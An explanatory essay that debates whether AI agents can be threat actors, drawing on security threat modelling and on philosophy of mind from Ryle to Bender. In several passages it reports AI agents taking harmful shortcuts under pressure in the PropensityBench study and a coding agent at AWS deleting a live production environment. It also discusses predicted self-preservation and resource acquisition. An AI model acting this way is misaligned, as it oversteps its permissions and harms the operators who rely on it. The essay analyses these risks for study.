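# The objection that treating AI systems as threat actors is a category error

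## What the objection claims

In computer security, a threat actor is the party whose choices drive a harm, such as a criminal after money, a foreign intelligence service, or an employee with a grudge. Some researchers who assess dangerous AI capabilities now treat the AI system itself as the threat actor. Critics call this a category error. They argue that an AI system is a tool and tools have no goals, so anyone who wants to understand the harm should look at the developers who build the system and the deployers who put it to use. The dispute matters in practice because the choice of actor largely determines what a safety test measures.

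### The actor in a threat model

A threat model is an explicit account of who or what could cause harm, how, to what target, and past which safeguards. Security teams write one before they spend money on defences, because a lock that stops a burglar won't stop a dishonest caretaker. The entry for the threat actor usually covers its goals, capabilities and opportunities, and most other entries depend on this one.

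*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), a test of language models, uses a threat model in which the threat actor is, unusually, an AI agent. The agent is a model together with scaffolding, the software that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools, memory and permissions, so that it chooses and carries out a series of actions towards an assigned task. The paper assumes that the agent is competent and goal-directed but not malicious. The danger is that, when short of time or resources, the agent takes a harmful shortcut to finish its task, breaching the rules and system boundaries that the threat model is meant to protect.

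Assessors need different tests depending on whether the threat actor is a criminal or the AI agent itself. For a criminal, they test whether the model supplies something the criminal lacks, such as working attack code. This is a capability assessment, which tests whether an AI system can do what the threat model requires. The criminal supplies the malicious intent, so the model's own tendencies matter only insofar as it helps or refuses, and the relevant safeguards are refusals, customer checks and filters that catch abusive requests. When the agent is the actor, assessors need to test other capabilities, such as whether it can get around access controls or copy itself to another machine. They also need to know its propensity, meaning how readily it does a harmful thing it is able to do, in given circumstances. Refusing strangers' requests is little help against this threat, and the useful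 safeguards are limits on what the agent can reach and monitoring of what it does.

The experiment shows why capability and propensity need separate tests. Sehwag's team gave each agent two simulated tools that would both complete the task, one safe and one harmful, with an explicit warning about the harmful one. They varied the pressure on the agent and the harmful tool's name. When the harmful tool had an innocent-sounding name, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini for choosing it rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the tool's function and the warning stayed the same. A capability test would miss that difference, because the agent could use both tools in either case. In this harsh set-up, correct calls to the safe tool returned error messages, so the score describes how an agent behaves when the safe option fails more than how it behaves in ordinary work.

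Misuse is harm in which a person directs an AI system towards a harmful end. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to attack around thirty organisations at once. The AI can act with a great deal of autonomy in such cases. *A double-edged bleeding edge*, by the security company Sophos, treats malicious use as a gradient, from attacks run by a human with help from AI to attacks run by the AI with little human involvement. All of these are still misuse, because a person supplies the harmful end, however many of the steps the AI chooses.

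A model can also cause harm that nobody wants by acting against its instructions or well beyond them. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have slipped out of human control, describes a case from December 2025. Someone asked a coding agent at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, to fix a routine bug. The agent deleted and rebuilt the live production environment, and a service went down for 13 hours. According to the paper, the system was working as designed. The case involved no criminal whose goals an analyst could study, which is one reason Bollinger and colleagues drew up a formal threat-actor profile for AI agents, to their knowledge the first for any non-human actor.

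### Harm without an adversary

Security analysts have long had a place for harm that nobody intends. The standard American taxonomy comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards body, and NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) sorts threat sources into four types:

- **Adversarial:** individuals, groups, organisations or states that seek to exploit an organisation's dependence on its computers.
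- **Accidental:** people who make mistakes in the course of their everyday duties.
- **Structural:** equipment, environmental controls or software that fail through ageing, exhausted resources or conditions outside their normal operating range.
- **Environmental:** natural disasters, and failures of outside infrastructure such as the power grid.

The assessor rates only adversaries on capability, intent and targeting, and rates other threat sources on the range of their effects, from minimal to sweeping. The assessor estimates likelihood from those three ratings for an adversary, and from historical evidence and other data for other sources. One event can have several possible sources. In NIST's example, a server may go offline because of an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut.

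This vocabulary lets the critics take harm from AI systems seriously without calling the system an adversary, because they can class it with software failures. But an agent like the one at AWS fits none of the four types well. It was not trying to exploit anybody. Its conduct looks most like an accident in the course of routine work, but the guide reserves that type for individuals. The agent was software, but by the account above nothing in it had aged, run out or broken.

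The choice of type matters because of what NIST calls threat shifting, in which adversaries respond to safeguards by waiting, picking a softer target, adding resources or changing their method. A worn-out disk does none of this, so past failure rates are a fair guide to disk failures. If AI agents tend to look for another path when one is blocked, an analyst who classifies them as a structural threat will underestimate the risk, especially just after adding a safeguard. Whether agents behave this way is an empirical question. The guide presents its taxonomy as a starting point that organisations may modify, so they could add a type for sources that adapt without hostility.

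### Ryle's visitor

Calling something a "category error" is a more serious charge than calling it a "mistake". Gilbert Ryle (1949), in *Descartes' myth*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Mind*, explains the idea with a foreigner on a first visit to Oxford or Cambridge. The visitor sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices, and asks where the University is. The University is the way all those places work together, so his error is expecting it to be one more of them, not overlooking a building. Ryle used the example to attack René Descartes's picture of the mind as a second, invisible thing that steers the body, which he called "false not in detail but in principle".

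Taken strictly, the objection is that an AI model is not the kind of thing that can be a threat actor, as a gang or a government can. In Ryle's usage, a sentence that mixes categories is absurd rather than true or false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* explains. On this reading, no experiment could support classing a model as a threat actor, just as no tour of Oxford could reveal the University as an extra building.

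Philosophers disagree about whether the charge is ever that strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, they have no agreed definition of a category mistake, and a minority has long held that such sentences are false rather than meaningless. W. V. Quine dismissed the view that they are meaningless as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". Whether a sentence sounds like a category mistake can also depend on the listener's assumptions. "The priest is pregnant" sounds like one only to someone who assumes that all priests are men. "The model is the threat actor" may well be a sentence of this sort, since it sounds odder to a reader who pictures a text box that answers questions than to one who pictures an agent with passwords and a long task to finish.

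Ryle's view of purposes also makes him an awkward ally for the critics. He thought that people go wrong when they take talk of purposes to name a hidden cause of what a person does. In another of his examples, team spirit is roughly the keenness with which cricketers do jobs such as bowling and batting, not a separate job. A critic who looks inside a model, finds only arithmetic and concludes that it has no goals is making something like the visitor's mistake. Ryle was writing about people, and nothing in his chapter shows that a language model has purposes. But critics cannot rule out purposes just by listing a model's parts.

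### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the objection has three premises and two conclusions:

1. A threat actor has goals.
2. AI systems are tools, and tools have no goals.
3. So AI systems cannot be threat actors.
4. Harm done with a tool is analysed through whoever wields it.
5. So the analysis of harm from AI systems belongs with the people who build and deploy them.

The premise that a threat actor has goals is a conceptual claim about how the term should be used. Official definitions support it less than one might expect. NIST's glossary entry for *threat actor* collects several definitions from different publications, and none of them mentions goals. One requires "an individual or a group posing a threat", while others refer only to a source of risk, or to instigators of risk who are able to do harm. Analysts' practice supports the premise better. They study an adversary's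 intent and include goals in threat models because doing so helps them narrow down which attacks to expect.

The premise about tools mixes a classification with a factual claim. Anoush Margaryan (2025) gives a clear version of it in *AI is not an agent*, written for the Oxford Internet Institute. She argues that an agent acts with forethought and intentionality, and monitors and reflects on its own conduct. Machines are "currently not capable of" this, she writes, so the person is the agent and the AI is the instrument. But if machines only lack these abilities for now, the claim is empirical and future systems could overturn it. Someone who calls a model a threat actor is then at worst mistaken about the facts, rather than making a category error. Being a tool also doesn't rule out having goals, since a sheepdog is a farmer's instrument and still pursues the sheep.

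The conclusion that AI systems cannot be threat actors follows from these two premises only if "goals" means the same thing in both, and this is the argument's weakest point. If having goals requires reflection and intentions of one's own, the claim that AI systems have none is fairly easy to defend. But it is then much harder to see why a threat actor must have goals, since a security analyst can predict an intruder's next move without considering whether the intruder can reflect. In a weaker sense, which researchers call goal-directedness, a system has a goal to the degree that the assumption that it pursues a certain outcome predicts its behaviour. A threat model needs only goal-directedness, and testing is the way to find out whether a given AI system has it.

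A critic can reply that an agent's goals come from the person who assigned the task. This is true of most agents at work today, and it is a good reason to study the person as well. But a fire investigator would still treat a hired arsonist as a suspect, even though someone else ordered the fire. At AWS, the agent was assigned a bug fix. Nobody had asked it to delete the production environment, so the harm came from how it pursued the goal.

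Analysing harm done with a tool through the person who wields it is usually a sound method. It works when the wielder's aims and skill largely determine what happens, as they do with a hammer. *When You Talk to Your Pet Brick, Does It Talk Back?*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, applies this method to computer security. It argues that no rogue AI is plotting against anyone's network, and that behind an AI attack there is either a person who wrote imperfect code or a person who aimed the tool. The AWS agent is hard to fit into this division. Nobody aimed it, so the fault has to lie in the code, but if "imperfect code" covers every harmful act that nobody intended, the phrase is little help in predicting which act comes next. The critics still have a solid point about this case, because an agent can delete a production environment only if its permissions allow it,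 and people set the permissions.

The argument needs another premise to reach its final conclusion about developers and deployers. In a case of misuse, the wielder is the criminal, who need not have built or deployed anything, so the wielder rule directs the analyst to the criminal. The additional premise could be that developers and deployers are best placed to prevent the harm, or that they ought to pay for it. Such a premise is about policy and morals, and it may well be right, but it does not depend on whether AI systems have goals.

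### Three claims that come apart

The objection gets much of its force from conflating three independent claims about what AI systems are, which description best predicts their behavior, and who is responsible for the harm. Margaryan combines the first and third in one sentence when she writes that the agency people ascribe to machines really passes to those who design and control them.

A critic can be right about what AI systems are and still be wrong about how to predict their behavior. People who play chess against a computer plan as they would against an opponent who wants to win, though few of them believe the program wants anything. Such a system is called a functional actor. It selects means, adapts to obstacles and affects the world as an actor would, regardless of what, if anything, goes on in its mind. A speaker at the Black Hat security conference, as reported in SC Media's *Black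 Hat*, came close to being right and wrong in this way. He complained that the industry was "anthropomorphizing these bits of math" and so governing AI agents badly, then objected that companies give agents access to sensitive data without checking the agents' intent.

The opposite combination is also coherent. Someone might grant that language models have goals of their own but think those goals are so weak or changeable that the user's instructions and the agent's permissions better predict what the agent does. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, dispute the question itself by rejecting the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual system. Their claim is about the nature of agency, and it leaves open how to predict what an agent with a company's passwords will do.

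Responsibility for a harm depends even less on whether the thing that caused it has goals. A guard dog has goals, and its owner relies on them, but the owner is liable if it bites someone. Employers are often responsible for what their employees do at work, even though employees are not tools. A kitchen knife has no goals, yet its maker does not go to prison when someone uses it in a stabbing. CSET's *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a 2024 report from a Georgetown University research centre, listed serious accidents, misuse and the allocation of responsibility as separate problems that AI agents could bring. Later debates have not always kept them separate. The "AI as Normal Technology" position combines a view of what AI is with a view of who should control it, and the 2026 quarrel over whether to call misbehaving agents "rogue" is largely about blame.

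Evidence for one of the claims therefore gives only limited support to the others. Measuring an agent's propensity to take harmful shortcuts helps predict its behavior but does not settle who should pay for the damage. Similarly, a court order that makes a deployer pay does not show what the agent will do the next time a safeguard blocks it.

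## What counted as an agent before language models, 1949 to 2019

Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that when we describe a person's purposes, we are not naming a hidden cause of their behavior. He left open what else could be described as having purposes. Daniel Dennett, his former doctoral student, took up that question in *Intentional Systems* (1971), using the example of a chess-playing computer. He described three strategies, which he called stances, that an opponent could use to predict the computer's next move.

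### Dennett's stances

From the physical stance, the player predicts the machine's move from its physical state and the laws of nature, tracing currents through the circuits. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that an unplugged computer won't answer. From the design stance, the player assumes that every part works as designed and predicts the move by following the program's instructions. In the same way, anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, the player treats the computer as a rational agent, works out what information it has and which goals it pursues, and expects the move that best serves those goals.

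Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. That left the intentional stance, which worked well enough to be useful. A typical chess position allows many legal moves but perhaps half a dozen sensible ones, so a player who assumes a sensible opponent has far fewer replies to prepare for.

Dennett also argued that the choice of stance depends on the task. The opponent takes the intentional stance, the engineer redesigning the program takes the design stance, and the repairman takes the physical stance. One person can switch between them without contradiction. A security analyst keeping an AI agent out of a payroll system is in the opponent's position. A developer who wants the next version to behave better is in the engineer's position, and the critics' advice to study the system's makers and construction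 is sound for that task.

Someone who takes the intentional stance toward a system assumes that it is well designed for its goals, so they will miss its blunders and cannot predict a malfunction. They must also make good guesses about what information the system has. A chess player who wrongly assumes that the program has no information about his weakness for certain exchanges will predict the wrong move, however rational the program is.

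In 1971 Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He called doubts about whether a computer really has beliefs and desires "misplaced". Someone who prefers to speak of "belief-analogues" will do the same calculation and reach the same prediction. In *True Believers* (1981), he made the bolder claim that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. This is a theory of what beliefs are, and many philosophers reject it. An analyst who names an AI system as a threat actor needs only the 1971 claim that people can explain and predict a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it.

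### Thermostats, lecterns and the risk of triviality

Dennett himself raised the worry that the intentional stance would be useless as a test of agency if everything passed. He joked that the lectern in his lecture room could count as a rational agent that believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Those beliefs and desires correctly predict that the lectern will not move, but everyone already knew that. The stance is useful only when it gives predictive power that the predictor did not already have.

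The thermostat is a harder case. Saying that it turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe" the room is warm enough does predict its behavior. Yet its beliefs are hardly about heat, because an engineer could connect the same mechanism to a water tank or a train's speed control. Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat step by step, giving it an eye that can spot shivering people, enough geography to infer that a building in Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and the ability to choose fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do and ties its internal states more firmly to this room and its temperature. Dennett drew no sharp line between these stages, so on his account being an intentional system is a matter of degree.

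*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a stricter test, a "unity condition". Its example is an animal that finds food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers all of those behaviours and nothing else, so "it wants food" captures a pattern that the chemistry misses. A simple thermostat always closes its switch by the same mechanism, and describing that mechanism leaves nothing for the supposed desire to explain. Security analysts could use this condition almost unchanged. If a program causes damage by one fixed route, they should describe the route and block it. If it reaches the same outcome by different routes as conditions change, a description in terms of goals will predict more.

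Robert Nozick raised a version of the objection that the pattern exists only for observers too limited to follow the mechanism. He asked Dennett to imagine Martians who could predict human beings particle by particle, as an engineer predicts a thermostat. Dennett replied that such Martians would miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless finger movements or vibrations of the vocal cords, all with nearly the same effect on the market. Martians who tracked only the particles would not see what those orders have in common. Similarly, the arithmetic inside an AI model may fully describe one run without showing what it has in common with many others.

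### Searle and "as-if" intentionality

The best-known opponent of this way of thinking was the Berkeley philosopher John Searle. He wrote about intentionality, the way mental states are about something, as thirst is about drink. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching one string of symbols to another. He follows the rules so well that people outside cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. He argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than he does in the room, so running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

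Searle was criticizing the computer scientist John McCarthy in particular, who had written that even thermostats "can be said to have beliefs". Searle thought this implication was enough to refute a theory of mind. He said people talk this way because "our tools are extensions of our purposes", so they naturally attribute their own aims to their tools. His view is close to the premise that tools have no goals, and it offers an explanation of why they seem to have them.

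Searle made the point more sharply in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), where he insisted that as-if intentionality is not a kind of intentionality. When he says that he is thirsty, he reports a real mental state, but when he says that his lawn is thirsty, he means only that it behaves as if it were. He also argued that anyone who erases this distinction has to find minds everywhere, since even a falling stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth.

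The falling stone is a serious objection to Dennett's theory of belief, but a much weaker one to using the intentional stance for prediction. As with the lectern, attributing a desire to the stone adds nothing, because the law of falling bodies already gives the whole prediction. Searle himself saw nothing "harmful, misleading, or philosophically mistaken" in as-if descriptions, so long as nobody takes them literally. His position therefore allows an analyst to predict an AI agent's next step from its as-if goals without making any claim about its mind.

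One part of Searle's 1980 argument bears on prediction. If a robot behaved just like a person, he wrote, it would be rational to credit it with intentionality, but only until people could account for its behaviour in some other way. People trying to predict what a system will do should accept a version of that rule, because when engineers can read from the code what a program will do, they have no need to guess at its goals. The mechanism also matters because two systems can behave alike in every case so far and then diverge if different mechanisms produce their behaviour. Someone who infers a goal from ten trials may be wrong about the eleventh. The remedy is more varied testing, whether or not the system is conscious.

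In 2014 Searle went further and drew a conclusion about danger in his review of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that could outthink people. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, quotes the central passage. Searle wrote that superintelligent computers rising up by themselves are "not a real danger" because such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". This is the category-error objection in its strongest form, since it predicts what machines will do from a claim about what they are.

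Even if Searle is right that computers are not conscious, it does not follow that they are harmless. Bostrom had written in a footnote that whether a machine could have true intentionality seemed irrelevant to his book's concerns, and MIRI explains why with one of Searle's own examples. Searle denied that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, literally played chess, since it was conscious of nothing. MIRI asks the reader to imagine being trapped on a human-sized board with Deep Blue steering the pieces. That person would care about which outcomes the machine promotes and how well it promotes them. Searle had argued in his review of the book that a malicious machine would need real malice, and therefore consciousness. But the AI researcher Stuart Russell, whom MIRI also quotes, had described a danger without malice. He predicted that any sufficiently capable system would tend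 to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its assigned task. Experimenters can test that prediction without determining whether the system is conscious.

MIRI's other example is less helpful. In 2012 faulty trading software at the firm Knight Capital made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost $440 million. The case shows that software can do great damage without malice, but nobody could have foreseen the loss by treating the program as a trader who wanted profits, because that assumption predicts the opposite. Only someone reading the code could have seen the fault. Software without malice can therefore do damage either because it pursues an assigned goal too well or because it is broken, and the intentional stance helps an analyst only with the first.

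### Agents without minds

Dennett and Searle both started from the mind. Two Oxford researchers, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, tried to define an agent without mentioning it. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set three conditions:

- **Interactivity:** the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can also change its state without a stimulus.
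- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether something meets the criteria for agency, such as adaptability, depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features that an observer has chosen to look at. In the early 1960s, for example, Donald Michie built a machine from matchboxes and beads that played noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position, and a bead drawn at random from the box decided the move. After each game the operator added beads for moves that had led to a win and removed beads for moves that had led to a loss. The machine is adaptable to an observer who sees only the games, because its strategy improves. But if the observer can see the boxes and knows the rule for the beads, nothing adapts at that level, because the operator is only applying a fixed rule.

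A critic can object that this makes agency too easy to attribute, since anyone who wants a machine to be an agent can pick a level at which it is one. The objection is fair if the question is what the machine is really like, but it matters less when the observer's purpose determines the level. A company protecting its servers sees what a program does to files and accounts but rarely how its makers trained it, so its threat model has to work at the level of the program's behavior.

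The definition is also limited for security work because it leaves out goals and rationality, so it yields weaker predictions than Dennett's stance. If a system is adaptable, an analyst should expect that it may respond differently after meeting a safeguard, which is a good reason not to class it with worn-out disks. But to predict what the new response will be, the analyst has to suppose that the system is pursuing something.

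Floridi and Sanders used the definition to separate the question of what caused a harm from the question of who is to blame for it, which people usually ask together. They treated morality as a threshold on what an observer can measure. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it, which for software can come down to comparing numbers. The test doesn't depend on free will or mental states. On this view a program can be the source of an evil action without being responsible for it, much as an animal can. Praising or blaming the program would be pointless, so the sanctions they proposed were to modify it, disconnect it from the network, or delete it. Security teams deal with a compromised machine in much the same way, without needing a theory of blame.

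Other computer ethicists worried about human responsibility. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to ask whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible. It holds the designer fully responsible for an agent that cannot modify its own table of rules. In *Un-making artificial moral agents*, Johnson and Miller (2008) objected to the choice of level. A description that shows only the machine's behaviour can hide the people who made it and put it to work, and they wanted any account of computer agency to keep machines tethered to those people. Their argument concerns the effects of a description, which can be bad even if the description predicts well. Floridi did not regard machines as the main thing to fear either. In the title of his later essay, *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the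 Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, "H.A.L" stands for "Humanity At Large".

### Robots as property

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that robots should be built, sold and treated in law as property. She later regretted the title because of the human history it calls up. She reasoned that people design and own robots and choose their goals, either directly or by choosing how they learn, so people decide what a robot is for and should answer for that decision. When people treat robots as companions or persons, she argued, they give machines care that they owe to one another, and they let responsibility shift from the owner to the robot.

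Bryson was recommending a legal and social arrangement, so her argument doesn't depend on whether a robot has goals, plans well or pursues an aim for days. She even said that people should avoid building robots to which they would have obligations. Some critics say that the analysis of harm belongs with builders and deployers. Her argument helps them a good deal if they want a rule about who is responsible for harm, but much less with prediction.

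The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes between looking back to find who was at fault for an accident and looking ahead to decide what duties a person has. Bryson's proposal is mostly about duties. She helped draft principles of robotics for a British research council, including one that it should always be possible to find out who is responsible for a robot. A register of owners would serve that aim regardless of what people believe about robot minds.

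Bryson also predicted that if the public comes to describe machines as actors in their own right, owners and makers will find it easier to escape blame. She argued for this but did not measure it. One could test it by comparing what happens to companies after similar incidents that the press and the courts describe differently. Floridi and Sanders had in effect predicted the opposite, since they thought people could name a machine as the source of a harm and keep the question of blame separate.

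### The tool AI debate

While philosophers argued about existing machines, a smaller group argued about what kind people would build next. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, started the exchange in 2012 with *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a critique of the organisation that became MIRI. He complained that its researchers assumed advanced AI would act on the world by itself and had neglected the possibility that it could be a tool instead.

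Karnofsky's model for a tool was Google Maps. It compares many routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one, and a user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. An advanced AI could work the same way. It would calculate which action best serves some aim, then explain that action, its likely results and the alternatives to a person, who would decide what to do. An agent would make the same calculation, then carry out the action itself. Karnofsky thought that software was ordinarily built as a tool and that this was much safer than building an agent, and he expected that developers could make very capable AI in that form.

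In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, answered that Google Maps is safe because its problem is small. Drivers know what a road is and can see whether a route is absurd. A system that searched for a way to cure a disease would be choosing among plans that no person could check in full, so a person's approval would not protect anyone. The system would also have to choose which of a large plan's countless consequences to show, which requires a good model of what people care about. If it chose its explanations by their effect on the reader, it would already be influencing the world through that reader. Yudkowsky predicted that developers of a powerful tool would face most of the safety problems they had hoped to avoid.

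His argument is strongest where people cannot check the output, and it hardly applies to a program that suggests a ten-line change to an experienced programmer. The safety of Karnofsky's design depends on a reader with the time, skill and inclination to refuse its recommendations. The design is also easy to undo, because a tool and an agent do the same difficult calculation and differ in the last step. A short program that carries out each recommendation would turn the tool into an agent.

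The roboticist Rodney Brooks defended a different version of the tool view in a 2014 blog post, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*. Brooks thought that a dangerous AI would need to be sentient and have a will of its own, and that nobody was close to building one. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he wrote that with spectacular luck the next thirty years would bring AI "with the intentionality of a lizard", and that robots using it would be useful tools. His forecast is hard to check because he named no behaviour that would show a lizard's intentionality. Karnofsky's version is easier to test, because anyone can see whether a program waits for a person before it acts.

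Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose out to agents even if the tools were safer. His economic reason was that having a person read and approve every step is slow and expensive, so a company that lets its system act will outcompete one that does not, most obviously in fast work such as trading. His technical reason was that systems that learn to choose actions can also choose which data to learn from, where to direct their attention and how long to keep computing, and these choices make them better even at giving answers. Branwen therefore expected developers to turn tools into agents deliberately, and customers to pay them for it. The "want" in his title is the kind of as-if talk that Searle allowed. The pressure he described comes from people and markets, and it would be just as strong if the machines had no inner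 life.

His prediction is easy to test against what companies do. It is right if approval steps disappear as the systems improve, including at companies that had promised to keep them, and wrong if companies go on requiring human approval for each consequential step without losing business.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed an alternative to both the passive tool and the single all-purpose agent in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He started from how people develop AI, through research and engineering that yields many separate products. He argued that as AI automates more of this work, development speeds up and the range of products grows until together they can do any task a general agent could. He called the result comprehensive AI services. Each service takes a defined task, works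 within limits on time and resources, delivers a result and stops. One service might draft plans, others might criticise them, and people would choose among the plans. Improvement comes from the development process as a whole, so no single machine has to rewrite itself.

Drexler accepted that some services would act on the world, and that careless or hostile people could build agents with broad and lasting aims. He claimed that nobody would need such agents to get the benefits of advanced AI. This answers part of Branwen's argument, since a company can let a service act quickly without giving it an open-ended goal. They differ over whether limits on these services will last. Drexler expected developers to keep tasks bounded and services separate because that is good engineering and gives customers what they asked for, while Branwen argued that each limit puts developers at a disadvantage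 and that competition wears it away. Evidence to decide between them would come from the length of the tasks companies assign, the breadth of the permissions granted for them, and how often a person checks the work along the way.

For threat modelling, Drexler's account would mostly support the critics. A service that stops when its task is done has little reason to hide, gather resources or resist correction, so the people who combine services and choose their goals would usually be better candidates for threat actors. But limiting a service's task does not limit the means it can use. The agent at AWS had a task as bounded as any in Drexler's report, but its permissions went far beyond what the task required.

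## Language models as text predictors and role-players, 2020 to 2024

Karnofsky, Branwen and Drexler were arguing about machines that nobody had yet built. AI companies went on to build language models. At first, a language model looked like an even safer tool than Karnofsky's example, Google Maps, because it only continued a piece of text. Much of the case that AI systems have no goals dates from these years and rests on how the models learned to continue text.

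### Predicting the next word

During training, a language model receives a passage with the last word missing and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, uses the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". "Deserved" and "expected" should get high probabilities, and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program compares the model's prediction with the real next word and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make that word more probable. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had about 175 billion parameters. To produce new text, the software picks one of the probable words, adds it to the passage and runs the model again.

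Training a language model to predict the next word does not reward it for changing anything outside the text. Programmers build the aim of winning into a chess computer, but a language model's training includes no comparable aim, unless predicting the next word counts as one.

### Form without meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system that learns from linguistic form alone cannot learn meaning. They defined form as whatever people can observe of language, such as marks on a page or the bytes of a text file, and meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language. They wrote this relation as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that a speaker can use it to convey. Someone who hears "Open the window!" understands it by working out *i* from *e*,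 in this case a wish about a particular window.

A language model learns from text, which contains expressions but not the intents behind them. Bender and Koller concluded that the model cannot learn which expressions go with which intents, however much text it has. Similarly, a person who knows no Chinese cannot learn what the words mean from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

They illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict how B will answer almost anything A writes. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus, which has never connected the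 word "coconut" with a coconut, replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often wrote that in reply to similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer. Its earlier replies had made sense only because A read meaning into them.

The argument includes both a claim about what understanding is and a prediction that a system of this kind will fail a sufficiently sensitive test. The prediction had good evidence in 2020. BERT, a Google language model, had done surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but its score fell to chance when researchers added negated versions of the questions so that particular words no longer revealed the answer. Bender and Koller had OpenAI's GPT-2 continue the phrase "Three plus five equals" five times. It never produced "eight", and they wrote that the problem was probably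 beyond any pure language model.

That forecast failed the same year, when OpenAI reported that GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers almost without error when given a few examples. AI systems have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Mitchell notes in The Yale Review.

The claim about understanding has lasted better, partly because its scope is narrow. Bender and Koller defined a language model as a system trained only to predict text, and they accepted that a system with other sources of information might learn some aspects of meaning. In reply to one objection, they agreed that a learner able to recognise unit tests in public code, which state what a program should output for a given input, would have partial access to what the code means. Developers have since added training on people's choices between rival answers and, for agents,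 on rewards for completing tasks. The original argument therefore applies directly to few of the systems in use today, though a critic can still doubt that the extra training provides enough access to meaning.

### Stochastic parrots

Bender developed the argument further with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (a different researcher from Melanie Mitchell). In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), they asked whether language models could be too big. They described a model as a system that haphazardly stitches together sequences of words from its training data, using statistics about how words combine, without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" refers to the element of chance. They argued that the output fools people because people habitually infer what a speaker believes and intends, and do the same with text that nobody meant.

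"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) describes risks that arise when people take a model's text seriously, and none of them requires a model with aims. Models that learn from the internet repeat its prejudices. Extremists could use a model to fill a message board with invented supporters, so that a recruit feels surrounded by like-minded people. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a translation program turned his "good morning" into "attack them". A security analyst would class the extremists' scheme as misuse and the arrest as an accident, without having to decide whether a model understands language.

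*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* also connects intent with accountability in a footnote. Some systems steer a model's output towards chosen topics or styles, but the paper does not count this steering as communicative intent. It suggests that one way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of the output. This is a doubtful test of intent, because the writer of an anonymous smear means to communicate something even if nobody can ever hold him to account. It works better as a demand that deployers answer for the text their systems produce.

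### What the authors say now

The phrase "stochastic parrot" soon came to cover several different claims. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates at least seven of them and rates each as dead, wounded or unkillable, depending largely on how far evidence could refute it. Someone who calls a model "only a stochastic parrot" may mean that it has no communicative intent, that it cannot reason, or that nobody should trust it.

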